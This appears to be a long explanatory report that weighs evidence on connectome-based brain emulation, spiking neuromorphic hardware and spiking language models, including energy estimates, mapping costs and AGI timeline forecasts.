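The reviewer was commenting on an experiment that a team at the University of Washington had rushed to publish in response to Eon. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly. They randomly linked 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They left the worm's wiring unchanged and trained a separate artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The training rewarded movements that resembled those of real flies.

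A model that connected a worm's wiring map to legs through a trained network walked very realistically, though worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues consider the model biologically meaningless, and they conclude that realistic behaviour does not prove that a model brain is realistic. All the learning took place in the network between the wiring map and the legs, so they think a randomly connected network could have replaced the wiring map.

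The experiment differs from Eon's system in how the brain connects to the body. Eon chose the connections by hand and used previously trained controllers, whereas the sphinx learned a new translation from brain to legs. In the version that appeared in August, Brunton and colleagues had also not tested a random or shuffled connectome in place of the worm's, an obvious control that one reviewer requested. Another reviewer pointed out that worms crawl and flies walk rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm.

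A third reviewer asked how the team would have known that the model was meaningless if they had used a fly's brain instead of a worm's. That question is hard to answer across the field. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), for instance, describes a controller that has the structure of the fly's connectome and learns to move a simulated fly. Such a controller can perform well either because the wiring suits the task or because training can make almost any large network perform well.

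Comparing the real wiring with altered wiring is one way to separate these explanations. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026) does this with rewired versions of the circuits. Its researchers wrote down their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable comparison afterwards. The strength of the evidence also depends on how the wiring is scrambled. The 2024 shuffle preserved little about the network except its overall mix of connection strengths. A stricter control would keep each neuron's total number of connections and change only its partners. If the real connectome still did better, that would be stronger evidence that the exact map matters.

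Another way is to train nothing. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026) uses a newer map that includes the nerve cord Eon lacked. The model has 172,433 neurons and keeps every parameter of the 2024 model at its published value. The researchers test it in three settings, including a simulated body that sends sensory signals back to the network, and aim to record where the wiring reproduces known biology and where it fails. This tests the wiring much better than Eon's video does, because no success can be the result of training.

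### Why a map leaves activity open

The fly model's failures point to what the map lacks. For example, the model did not predict that a type of neuron called Phantom would make the fly extend its proboscis. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and it connects to another inhibitory neuron, so its activity may lift inhibition on the feeding circuit. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there is no inhibition to lift. Real neurons often fire without any stimulus, and the map doesn't show how much.

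The model also wrongly predicted that a neuron type called Usnea was unimportant for feeding on sugar. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model ignores. In Usnea neurons only, they disabled a gene needed to make neuropeptides, and the flies behaved as they did when those neurons were silenced.

Other gaps affect every neuron. The number of synapses only approximates the strength of a connection, which also depends on the receptors in the receiving cell. Electron microscope images of the fly do not show gap junctions, the direct electrical links between some neurons. Glutamate can excite or inhibit in flies, and nobody can yet predict which it does at each connection across the brain. When the researchers assumed that it excites but kept the wiring the same, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the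 share of false alarms in the screen of 106 cell types rose from 1 to 16 percent.

Hunger, mating and recent experience also change how a fly responds to the same taste. The map records one animal at one moment and omits the rules by which its synapses would have changed. Andregg acknowledges that Eon's fly can't form long-term memories.

Recordings of living brains can fill only some of these gaps, because different settings can fit the same recordings. In the fly model, for example, someone could double both the 7-millivolt threshold and the 0.275 millivolts that each synapse contributes. The neuron would fire at exactly the same moments as before, because its inputs and its threshold would have grown by the same factor. A recording of its spikes, however long, cannot show which version is right. An electrode could show this by raising the neuron's voltage by 10 millivolts, which would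 make it fire only if it had the lower threshold.

Real circuits allow far more of this kind of ambiguity. In 2004 Eve Marder's laboratory simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit from the crustacean stomach, each with different settings. Hundreds of thousands of them produced a realistic rhythm, even though some of their settings differed widely from one version to another. For the same reason, Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to stimulate neurons systematically and measure the effects, instead of only observing them. They call the resulting map of causal influences an "effectome".

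Knowing what a circuit is for can also help narrow down the settings that a wiring map leaves out. The visual model that Eon borrowed covers 64 types of neuron in the fly's motion-detecting system. Its designers fixed the wiring and trained the remaining settings until the network could detect motion, and the resulting activity matched many recordings from real flies. This is good evidence that wiring and a known task can together predict much of a circuit's activity. The method is harder to apply to most of a human brain, because nobody can specify the task as exactly.

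### Whether the fly model is an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a "minimal brain emulation" if it meets their minimum requirements for an emulation. Their criteria cover seven properties, each on a scale that starts at pure simulation. The table shows where the 2024 fly model falls on these scales.

| Property | Fly model of 2024 | Emulation end of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Measured connectome of the brain | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
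| Share of neurons | Most of the brain, no nerve cord | About the whole body |
| Cell types | Excitatory or inhibitory | Diverse types, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | None | Full, with connections that grow and disappear |
| Neuron model | Point neurons | Neurons divided into compartments |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | Fine enough for spikes | Microseconds or faster |

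The model does best on wiring. Its 127,400 neurons are just over 91 percent of the 139,255 in the finished FlyWire map, which passes the report's 90 percent threshold for a "whole brain". But the model is at the pure-simulation end of the scale on plasticity and neuromodulation. It is hard to call such a model an emulation of a fly, though it reproduces a few circuits for roughly the right reasons. Eon's additions don't change the grades much, because a body provides feedback but doesn't make the brain model more detailed.

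Zanichelli and colleagues separately grade a model's behaviour, from simple responses to complex behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and its learning, over timescales from seconds to years. The fly model responds to stimuli but does not learn. This is a serious limitation for a route to general intelligence, because the circuits the model predicts well are mostly innate. Evolution has wired a fly to eat sugar, but a chemist's knowledge depends on synaptic changes made by learning. Success with the feeding reflex is weak evidence that a wiring map would capture those changes.

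### From flies to mammals

Researchers have mapped the fly's nervous system better than that of any other animal its size. Besides the FlyWire map of the brain, they have connectomes of the brain and nerve cord together from one female and one male, though they still have to identify many of the sensory and motor neurons. The larval zebrafish is next. By autumn 2025, several teams had imaged its whole brain in enough detail to see synapses, and people were correcting the automated tracing of its neurons.

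Mapping of mammal brains is much further behind. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely mapped piece of a mouse brain was still a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, and people had checked only a small fraction of its neurons. Projects at the time aimed for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent. In a similar piece of human cortex, people had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 identified cells.

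Recording neural activity is further behind still. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and roughly half of the worm's neurons. They usually capture 1 to 30 images a second, too few to catch individual spikes, and last minutes or hours while the animal's head is held still. A newer technique that images voltage directly has followed tens of thousands of zebrafish neurons nearly fast enough to catch individual spikes, but only briefly. No one has recorded every spike from every neuron in any animal.

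Better microscopes will probably not close this gap for mammals soon, because most neurons in a living mammal's brain lie too deep for light to reach easily. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect researchers to map large brains well before they can make comparable recordings. A model of a mouse or human brain would have to rely on the wiring even more than the fly model does, and researchers would have much less data for finding its errors.

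## Whether spiking hardware adds abilities or only saves energy

Researchers who cannot copy a brain that has already learned must train a network instead, and spikes make training harder. Builders of spiking hardware accept this because they expect their networks to use less energy than conventional ones. Some also expect the hardware to give AI new abilities, mainly continual learning and fast adaptation. Much of the evidence for lower energy use comes from estimates, but it is still considerably better than the evidence for new abilities.

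### Why spikes are hard to train

To apply gradient descent, a program has to calculate how the network's error would change if a connection became slightly stronger. For a connection of strength w onto a neuron with voltage v, the chain rule of calculus gives:

dE/dw = dE/ds × ds/dv × dv/dw

E is the error, and s is 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a neuron fires at 20 millivolts and its voltage, v, has reached 17.7. A slightly stronger connection would raise v to 17.8, but the neuron still wouldn't fire, so the error would stay the same. The slope ds/dv is therefore zero, which makes the whole product zero, and a product of zero doesn't show that the neuron almost fired. Exactly at the threshold the slope is infinite, which is no more useful.

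Hunter, Shuvo and Roy (2026), in *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control*, use the most common remedy, a surrogate gradient. The neurons spike as usual while the network runs. When the program calculates the corrections, it replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αx))

Here x is the voltage's distance from the threshold, and α sets how steep the curve is. If α is 1 per millivolt, the slope is 0.25 at the threshold, 0.083 for the neuron at 17.7 millivolts and about 0.00005 for one at 10 millivolts. Training therefore corrects a neuron that almost fired far more than one that was far from firing.

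Strictly speaking, these corrections are for a different, smoother network, but in practice they usually reduce the error. Computing them takes a lot of memory and time, though. A neuron's voltage depends on its earlier voltages, so the program has to record every time step and work backwards through them all. A network that takes 100 steps to classify a picture must store about 100 times as many intermediate values as one that takes a single step. The steps must also run in order, which GPUs do inefficiently.

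Converting a trained conventional network to a spiking one avoids most of this but loses precision. If firing rates replace the units' outputs, 0.6 becomes six spikes in ten steps. Ten steps can represent only eleven values, so 0.64 also becomes six spikes, and distinguishing it from 0.60 takes many more steps. Every extra spike uses energy, which reduces the saving from using spikes.

A third remedy does not use gradients. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse typically strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. The change shrinks as the gap between the two spikes grows. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a gap of 5 milliseconds produces 78 percent of the maximum change, and a gap of 40 milliseconds produces 14 percent. The rule uses only information available at the synapse, so a chip can apply it without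 sending errors backwards through the network. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) gives Intel's Loihi as an example of a chip with circuits for such local learning. TrueNorth and SpiNNaker more typically run networks trained elsewhere.

Local learning rules adjust each synapse using only the activity near it, so a synapse deep inside a network gets no information about whether the final answer was right. Some rules add a reward signal that reaches every synapse, but a single number can't show which of a million synapses contributed to the right answer. Training with surrogate gradients or converting a trained conventional network into a spiking one gives better results on most tasks.

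### Language models that use spikes

The largest spiking language models all start from a conventional model that someone else trained. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion connection strengths and was trained on 18 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). They changed its architecture and trained it on another 150 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the original amount, using hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX.

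They then turned the numbers passing through the model into spikes. Suppose a unit outputs 2.6 and the threshold is 0.5. Dividing 2.6 by 0.5 and rounding gives 5 spikes. If the next connection has a strength of 0.3, a conventional chip multiplies 2.6 by 0.3 and gets 0.78. A spiking chip can add 0.3 once for each spike and multiply the sum by the threshold, which gives 0.75. The model can also send the 5 in binary, as 101, which takes three steps but only two spikes, one worth 4 and the other worth 1.

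These units omit the leak of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron because Pan and colleagues found that the leak made large models harder to train. On a GPU, the program skips the spikes and uses the integer 5 instead. The spikes therefore mainly encode numbers that a conventional model would also produce, and there is no reason to expect this procedure to add an ability.

SpikingBrain-7B scored 65.8 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, while the Qwen model it was built from scored 74.2. Its developers ran this test before adding spikes. In a separate comparison, adding spikes lowered average accuracy by one to two points. The developers also expanded Qwen into a 76-billion-parameter model that uses about 12 billion parameters for each token, but it still scored slightly below the 7-billion-parameter original.

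SpikingBrain's best-known result is an estimate that it would start answering a four-million-token prompt over 100 times sooner than Qwen. The team extrapolated this from a measured 26.5-fold speed-up at one million tokens because they lacked the resources to run Qwen at four million. The model ran on ordinary Nvidia GPUs, and the speed-up comes from its linear attention, not its spikes. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones.

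*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) needed much less training than its predecessor. The researchers converted Qwen3-4B into a 5-billion-parameter model with 14 billion tokens of continued training, then trained it to follow instructions. It came within about four points of Qwen3-4B on MMLU. A version trained to reason at length fell further behind on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, solving 33 percent of the 2024 problems against 77 percent for Qwen's reasoning model. Training it to imitate the stronger model raised its score to 47 percent. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hard problems in their training data. That is plausible, so the gap isn't good evidence against spikes.

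*Spike-driven Large Language Model* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports a method that can add spikes to existing models without retraining them. The paper tests it on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Meta's LLaMA2-7B.

| Converted model | Original | Further training | Test | Original's score | Converted score | Ran on | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 150 billion tokens | MMLU | 74.2 | 65.8 before spikes | GPUs | Estimated |
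| SpikingBrain-76B | Qwen2.5-7B | 160 billion tokens | MMLU | 75.3 | 73.6 before spikes | GPUs | Estimated |
| SpikingBrain2.0-5B | Qwen3-4B | 14 billion tokens | MMLU | 73.1 | 69.0 | GPUs | Chip simulation |
| Spike-driven LLM | LLaMA2-7B | None | Average of six question-answering tests | 70.4 | 66.4 | GPUs | Estimated |

Comparing a spiking model with a full-precision original is somewhat unfair, since engineers can also save energy by compressing a conventional model so that its numbers are stored in four bits. Xu and colleagues also compared their spiking version of LLaMA2-7B with compressed versions. The spiking version scored 61.1%, and the best compressed version scored 60.6%.

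Conversion to spiking form reduced accuracy more on arithmetic than on general knowledge. LLaMA3-8B solved 49 percent of a set of school mathematics problems before conversion, but only 19 percent after conversion with eight time steps per value. With 32 steps and finer connection strengths it solved 47 percent, but the estimated energy use rose sixfold.

### What the energy figures measure

None of these four models has an energy figure from a working neuromorphic chip. Xu and colleagues counted operations and multiplied them by a standard energy cost: 4.6 picojoules for a multiplication followed by an addition, and 0.9 picojoules for an addition alone. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. They estimated 3.97 joules for the four-bit conventional version of LLaMA2-7B and 0.67 for the spiking one, a sixfold saving. The two models do almost the same number of operations, 0.86 trillion and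 0.75 trillion after an adjustment for their low precision, so the saving breaks down as:

(0.86 ÷ 0.75) × (4.6 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 1.15 × 5.1 ≈ 5.9

Nearly all of the estimated energy saving comes from the assumed difference between the energy needed to multiply and to add. The researchers start with assumed figures for 32-bit numbers and count a four-bit operation as an eighth of a 32-bit one, so a four-bit multiplication and addition together use about 0.58 picojoules. Yet the SpikingBrain paper, which shares several authors with theirs, uses 0.23 picojoules for the same operation with eight-bit numbers, which ought to take more energy. A lower baseline would make the saving smaller. Xu and colleagues describe such estimates as suitable for qualitative comparisons and acknowledge that real systems also spend energy on moving data and on control.

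A chip must fetch a connection strength before multiplying by it, so the energy used to move data matters a great deal. Pan and colleagues estimate that SpikingBrain's arithmetic uses 85 percent less energy with spikes than with eight-bit multiplication. But a chip can skip the fetching only for channels that send no spikes, which make up 18 percent of the total. If fetching and arithmetic each used half of the energy, the total saving would be about 52 percent. The researchers call their assumptions about the hardware idealised.

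Pan and colleagues got a more modest result from a chip simulation for SpikingBrain2.0. They found that a spiking circuit running at 500 megahertz would draw 46.5 percent less power than an eight-bit conventional one and take up 70.6 percent less area. Those savings would be useful, especially in a phone or a robot, but nobody has manufactured the circuit.

Better evidence comes from language models on Intel's Loihi 2. In preliminary results from 2025, Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues reported that a 370-million-parameter model produced up to three times as many tokens per second as conventional language models on a small GPU and used half the energy. Xu and colleagues cite a later figure of four times the throughput at a tenth of the energy, from related work on several Loihi 2 chips.

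These models ran on real neuromorphic hardware, but they are tiny by current standards, and their units exchange 16-bit numbers rather than all-or-nothing spikes. Their connection strengths are all −1, 0 or 1, so they need no matrix multiplication, which would save work on other chips too. The comparison also changes both the model and the chip, so measuring the chip's contribution would require running the same model on both chips, with software suited to each.

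### Continual learning and fast adaptation

The claim that spiking hardware adds abilities starts from a real weakness of language models. When engineers train a model again, it can lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Fellous and colleagues point out that people consolidate new memories every night with little damage to old ones.

Language models can already pick up a new word or an unfamiliar task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their connection strengths. They lack a way to retain what they pick up permanently and efficiently. The spiking language models lack this too, because their connection strengths stay fixed during use, like those of the models they came from.

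A fair test of the hardware would compare a spiking system with a good conventional system of similar size on the same tasks, in the same order, with the same data. It would also run the spiking system's learning rule on an ordinary computer. If the rule worked equally well there, the ability would come from the algorithm, and the chip would at most add speed or save energy.

An experiment on smell shows why the choice of baseline matters. In 2020 Nabil Imam of Intel and Thomas Cleland of Cornell University reported that a network on the first Loihi chip had learned to identify ten gases from one example of each, without forgetting the gases it had learned earlier. A deep-learning system needed about 3,000 times as many examples. Nik Dennler and colleagues later repeated parts of the study and found that a simple lookup table could match or beat the network's results. The network had been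 tested on noisy copies of the recordings it had learned from, so it only had to match them to what it had stored. It did poorly on new recordings of the same gases.

The strongest case so far is *Real-Time Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), by Elvin Hajizada and colleagues. Their spiking network learned to recognise new objects from a few examples as they arrived, using a local rule on the chip. It protected old knowledge by adding neurons for new objects and making established neurons harder to change. Its accuracy was competitive with conventional methods that keep retraining on stored examples. Each update took 0.33 milliseconds and 0.05 millijoules, while the best alternative on a small GPU took 23.2 milliseconds and 281 millijoules.

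The advantage is large, about 70-fold in time and 5,600-fold in energy. A small battery-powered robot might be able to learn all day with this system but not with the alternative. But the accuracy was similar, and a conventional chip could also add neurons and protect old ones. The result is good evidence that neuromorphic hardware can make some kinds of continual learning fast and energy-efficient enough to use. It doesn't show that conventional systems cannot learn this way, and learning to recognise a few new objects is a much smaller task than updating all the knowledge stored in a language model.

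Hunter and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of spikes themselves. They trained simulated two-legged walkers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. One version chose actions with a conventional network, and the other with a spiking network trained with surrogate gradients. Everything else was the same, including the conventional networks that judged the actions during training, and both versions ran on an ordinary computer.

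Hunter and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the spiking and conventional walkers at any of four network sizes. With the largest networks, the spiking walkers averaged 274 points and the conventional ones 225, on a task that counts as solved at 300. Seven of the ten spiking walkers reached 300, compared with eight of the ten conventional ones. Training took 61 minutes on average for the spiking version and 21 for the conventional one. The researchers did not report energy use because their readings were inconsistent.

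Hunter and colleagues call the two practically equivalent, which is a little too strong. Scores varied so much between runs that ten runs of each could easily have missed a true difference of 100 points. The results show no sign that spikes help a walker learn, but they don't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Each walker also trained on only one task, so the experiment did not test whether spiking networks forget less.

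### Watts per neuron

Publicity for neuromorphic machines often compares their power use with the brain's. Darwin Monkey, the Zhejiang University machine, uses about 2,000 watts for 2 billion neurons. A human brain uses about 20 watts for 86 billion:

2,000 watts ÷ 2 billion = 1 microwatt per neuron

20 watts ÷ 86 billion ≈ 0.23 nanowatts per neuron

Darwin Monkey uses one microwatt per neuron, about 4,300 times as much as the brain. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need 86 kilowatts, which is modest for a data centre.

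The gap in power use is wider per synapse than per neuron. Darwin Monkey has 100 billion synapses and uses about 20 nanowatts for each, while a brain with 100 trillion synapses uses about 0.2 picowatts for each, 100,000 times less.

However, power per neuron can understate the hardware's efficiency, because electronic neurons can run faster than living ones and do more work in the same time. Hala Point uses up to 2,600 watts for 1.15 billion neurons, or about 2.3 microwatts each, which is about 10,000 times the power of a living neuron. Intel says it can run them about 20 times faster than a brain. If it draws full power at that speed, each neuron uses about 0.11 microjoules per second of simulated time, about 490 times as much as a living neuron uses in a second.

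Both calculations divide a machine's total power by its capacity, regardless of what it is running. But power varies with activity, and a neuron that uses little electricity because it is idle isn't efficient in any useful sense. The brain's 20 watts also includes cell maintenance, which a chip doesn't need, while the published figure for a chip may or may not include its power supply and cooling. The ratios are therefore accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. Someone choosing a computer also needs a different ratio, because the alternative to a neuromorphic chip is a GPU.

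### Whether cheaper computing leads to more ability

Hardware that only saves energy could still lead to more capable AI, because a developer who gets more computing for the same money can train a larger model on more data. DeepMind concluded from its Chinchilla experiments that model size and training data should increase in equal proportion. With ten times the computing, a developer following this rule could train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text.

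An energy saving lets a developer do more computing, but how much more depends on whether money or power is the limit. Suppose electricity makes up a fifth of the cost of running an AI system and chips make up the rest. Cutting electricity use tenfold would lower the total cost by only 18 percent, enough to buy about 22 percent more computing. But if a data centre already uses all the power its grid connection can supply, the same saving would allow ten times as much computing.

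The spiking language models cannot yet help much with training, the most expensive step, since their developers trained them on GPUs and started from models that others had also trained on GPUs. The estimated energy savings apply to running a finished model. These savings could still improve ability indirectly, because reasoning models generate long chains of text before they answer, and reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt each problem many times. With the same amount of energy, a more efficient model could reason for longer and make more attempts.

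AI models are also becoming more energy-efficient on conventional hardware. Xu and colleagues estimate that compressing LLaMA2-7B to four-bit numbers cuts its energy use to an eighth without any spikes, although it loses some accuracy. The benefit of a neuromorphic chip is the additional energy it saves, weighed against the cost of adapting the software.

### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, proposed a more radical way to save energy in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). Ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware, so a trained model's knowledge survives when the machine breaks. Hinton calls such knowledge immortal. Keeping software separate requires chips whose transistors behave almost identically and enough power to keep every digit reliable.

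He suggested giving this up. In an analogue circuit, a voltage can represent a neuron's activity and a conductance can represent a connection's strength. The current is the product of the two, and currents that meet on a wire add up. The circuit thus does a neural network's basic arithmetic with very little energy. No two circuits would be exactly alike, but each could learn to use its own quirks. Manufacturers could then tolerate large variations between devices, which might make the devices very cheap.

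Hinton used the term "mortal computation" for computing in which the learned knowledge would work only on the device that learned it and would be lost when that device failed. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit was similarly tied to its own chip. Loihi 2, Darwin3 and SpiNNaker2 are digital, so what they learn is immortal in Hinton's sense.

Mortal hardware would need a different way of learning, because backpropagation requires an exact description of the calculation that produced an error, and nobody has one for a circuit with unknown irregularities. Hinton's alternative runs the network forwards twice, once on real data and once on false data. Each layer adjusts its own connections to become more active for the real data and less active for the false data. On small image-recognition problems, this method worked nearly as well as backpropagation, though somewhat more slowly. Hinton did not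 expect it to replace backpropagation where power is plentiful.

A mortal device could still teach a new one, which would receive the same inputs and learn to produce the same outputs, including the probability the old device gave to each wrong answer. Digital copies of a model can share what they learn much faster. A thousand copies can each train on different documents and then average the changes in their connection strengths, so that every copy learns from all the documents. Mortal devices cannot do this, because the same conductance has different effects in different circuits.

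In 2023 Hinton said that this ability to share knowledge had persuaded him that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence, even though it uses a lot of power. Mortal hardware might suit a cheap appliance that learns one job in one place. General intelligence would require much more teaching, since a company that wanted a million experts on mortal hardware would have to teach each one separately.

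## Whether a copied brain or conventional AI would come first

A copied brain would be a route to general intelligence only if it worked before conventional AI reached that level. If it came later, engineers would already have AGI, though the copied brain could still be valuable to science and medicine.

### What a human copy would cost

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects that the cost of mapping a brain's wiring will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price a map of 86 billion neurons would cost about $86 billion, and researchers would still have to pay for recording, modelling and validation.

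For this to happen, mapping costs would have to fall much faster than they have so far. Schons puts the first roundworm map, from 1986, at about $16,500 per neuron, and recent maps of small animals such as fruit flies at about $100. The cost per neuron therefore fell 165-fold in nearly four decades, halving about every five years. To fall from $100 to $1 by 2030, it would have to halve at least once a year.

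Fly neurons are also small and relatively easy to trace. In rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron, because a person can spend 40 hours or more correcting one mouse neuron. Schons expects software to take over nearly all of this work soon. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that Google Research released in 2025, cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, which would lower the rodent cost to about $12.50 per neuron. That is nearly low enough for a billion-dollar map of a mouse brain. Proofreading a human brain at the same price would still cost over $1 trillion, so the $1 projection assumes another large improvement.

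*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo posted on the forum LessWrong, bases its cost estimate on the microscopes instead. Scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 machine-years and cost around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue first, would take about 900,000 machine-years at its present speed. The memo estimates that combining this method's resolution with the speed of another microscope, which is 56 times faster, would reduce the total to 16,000 machine-years and about $4 billion. Nobody has built equipment that does both, and the faster microscope cannot yet resolve enough detail to trace every neuron.

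Schons guesses that the whole project would cost tens of billions of dollars and produce the first human emulation by the late 2040s, after a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion. He calls these numbers optimistic, and they depend on somebody first emulating a brain with under a million neurons, which he thinks could happen in three to eight years. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later, as late as the 2090s. His total must also assume cheaper equipment, because he expects the first human wiring map alone to cost about $100 billion at current prices.

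Four AI companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, over eight times the price of the $86 billion map, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. But brain emulation, a field of fewer than 500 people, couldn't absorb such sums quickly. The memo's writer expects extra money to have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

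### Eon's two-year plan for a mouse

Eon Systems set itself a much earlier deadline. In March 2026 it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Schons thinks recent advances make a complete mouse wiring map possible in about five years for $100 million. Eon would therefore have to map the whole brain, fit a model to it and test the model in less time than Schons estimates for the map alone.

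Eon could meet its deadline with a less demanding model. Researchers have already simulated a whole mouse cortex with wiring generated from databases, and Eon could connect a similar model to a simulated body. Michael Andregg, who holds that uploading comes in degrees, might count this as a success. But such a model would not copy any particular mouse or learn as a mouse does, and it would be poor evidence that a human copy was close. Henry Markram's missed ten-year deadline for simulating a human brain is another reason to discount builders' own deadlines.

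### Scanning and functionalisation

The memo divides emulation into two problems, scanning and functionalisation. Scanning means reading out the state of one brain, including which neurons connect and how strongly. Functionalisation means finding the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and synapses change. A scan without these rules is like an artificial neural network's connection strengths without the program that runs it.

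Functionalisation is harder for slower processes. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and researchers have good equations for this. Learning changes the strength of synapses over minutes or hours, and the brain adds and removes synapses over days or weeks. Most estimates of what emulation requires, including those in the 2025 report, leave out these slower changes. According to the memo, a model without them might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

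Researchers can't watch the slow changes happen across a brain, because microscopes that resolve every synapse work on dead tissue and can capture each synapse only once. An alternative considered in the memo is to grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, kill them at a chosen moment and measure their molecules. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements it would take, because nobody has tried to learn the complete rules for even one type of neuron.

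The writer argues that the learning rules must be accurate because antidepressants, lack of sleep and a small change in a single enzyme can all alter mood or thinking, while people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. From this, the writer infers that the brain tolerates errors in its fast signalling better than errors in its learning rules. The inference is shaky because another of the examples, benzodiazepines, are sedatives that impair memory and act directly on fast signalling by strengthening inhibition between neurons.

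The writer then asks how long emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow and did all the analysis and design. Some steps would still take time because they involve living cells or chemical treatment:

| Step | Estimated time | What AGI could not speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rules | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
| Testing on mice | 2 to 4 months | Each correction may need another scan |
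| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Chemical preparation takes at least several weeks |

These steps mostly have to be done in sequence, so together they take 7 to 20 months. The memo gives six months as a very optimistic minimum and describes more than a year as more realistic. Its summary, however, gives "several years", which leaves more room for failed attempts.

The memo concludes that emulations will almost certainly come after AGI and will then be too expensive to compete with it. An emulation might run at up to five times human speed, but an hour of its thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's work. This comparison uses current computing prices, which will probably fall, though cheaper computing would help conventional AI too.

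The writer used Anthropic's language model Claude for many of the calculations and left most of the appendices to it, so the exact figures deserve less trust than the order of the steps. The memo has had little scrutiny. One commenter on LessWrong called it correct and important, but mostly advised the writer to explain how AI helped produce it.

### How fast conventional AI is advancing

Researchers can already track conventional AI's results from one model to the next. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reported 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered its figures for recent models by up to a fifth. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons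 of Frontier AI Models* included Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

Progress in mathematics has been even faster. In July 2025, the best AI model scored about 5 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the set in September 2026.

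High scores on such tests don't prove general intelligence. The tasks have clear goals and checkable answers, and much professional work has neither. Scores can also depend on the software around a model. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent with one set of supporting software and 99.9 percent with another on the same day. The foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

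Still, these systems can do a wide range of intellectual work, while the best fruit-fly model reproduces parts of feeding and grooming and cannot learn.

### Comparing the forecasts

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive span decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The institute defined AGI as AI that would beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

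Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032, though their question used a different definition. Some prominent researchers doubt that language models will lead to general AI. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, as calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

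| Milestone | Forecast | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation of a brain with under a million neurons | About 2029 to 2034 | Schons |
| AGI | Probably about 2031 to 2036 | The memo's writer |
| First general AI system | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| Mouse emulation | 2030s, or ten years later | Schons |
| AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 | Superforecasters' median |
| AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | Experts' median |
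| Human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Schons |

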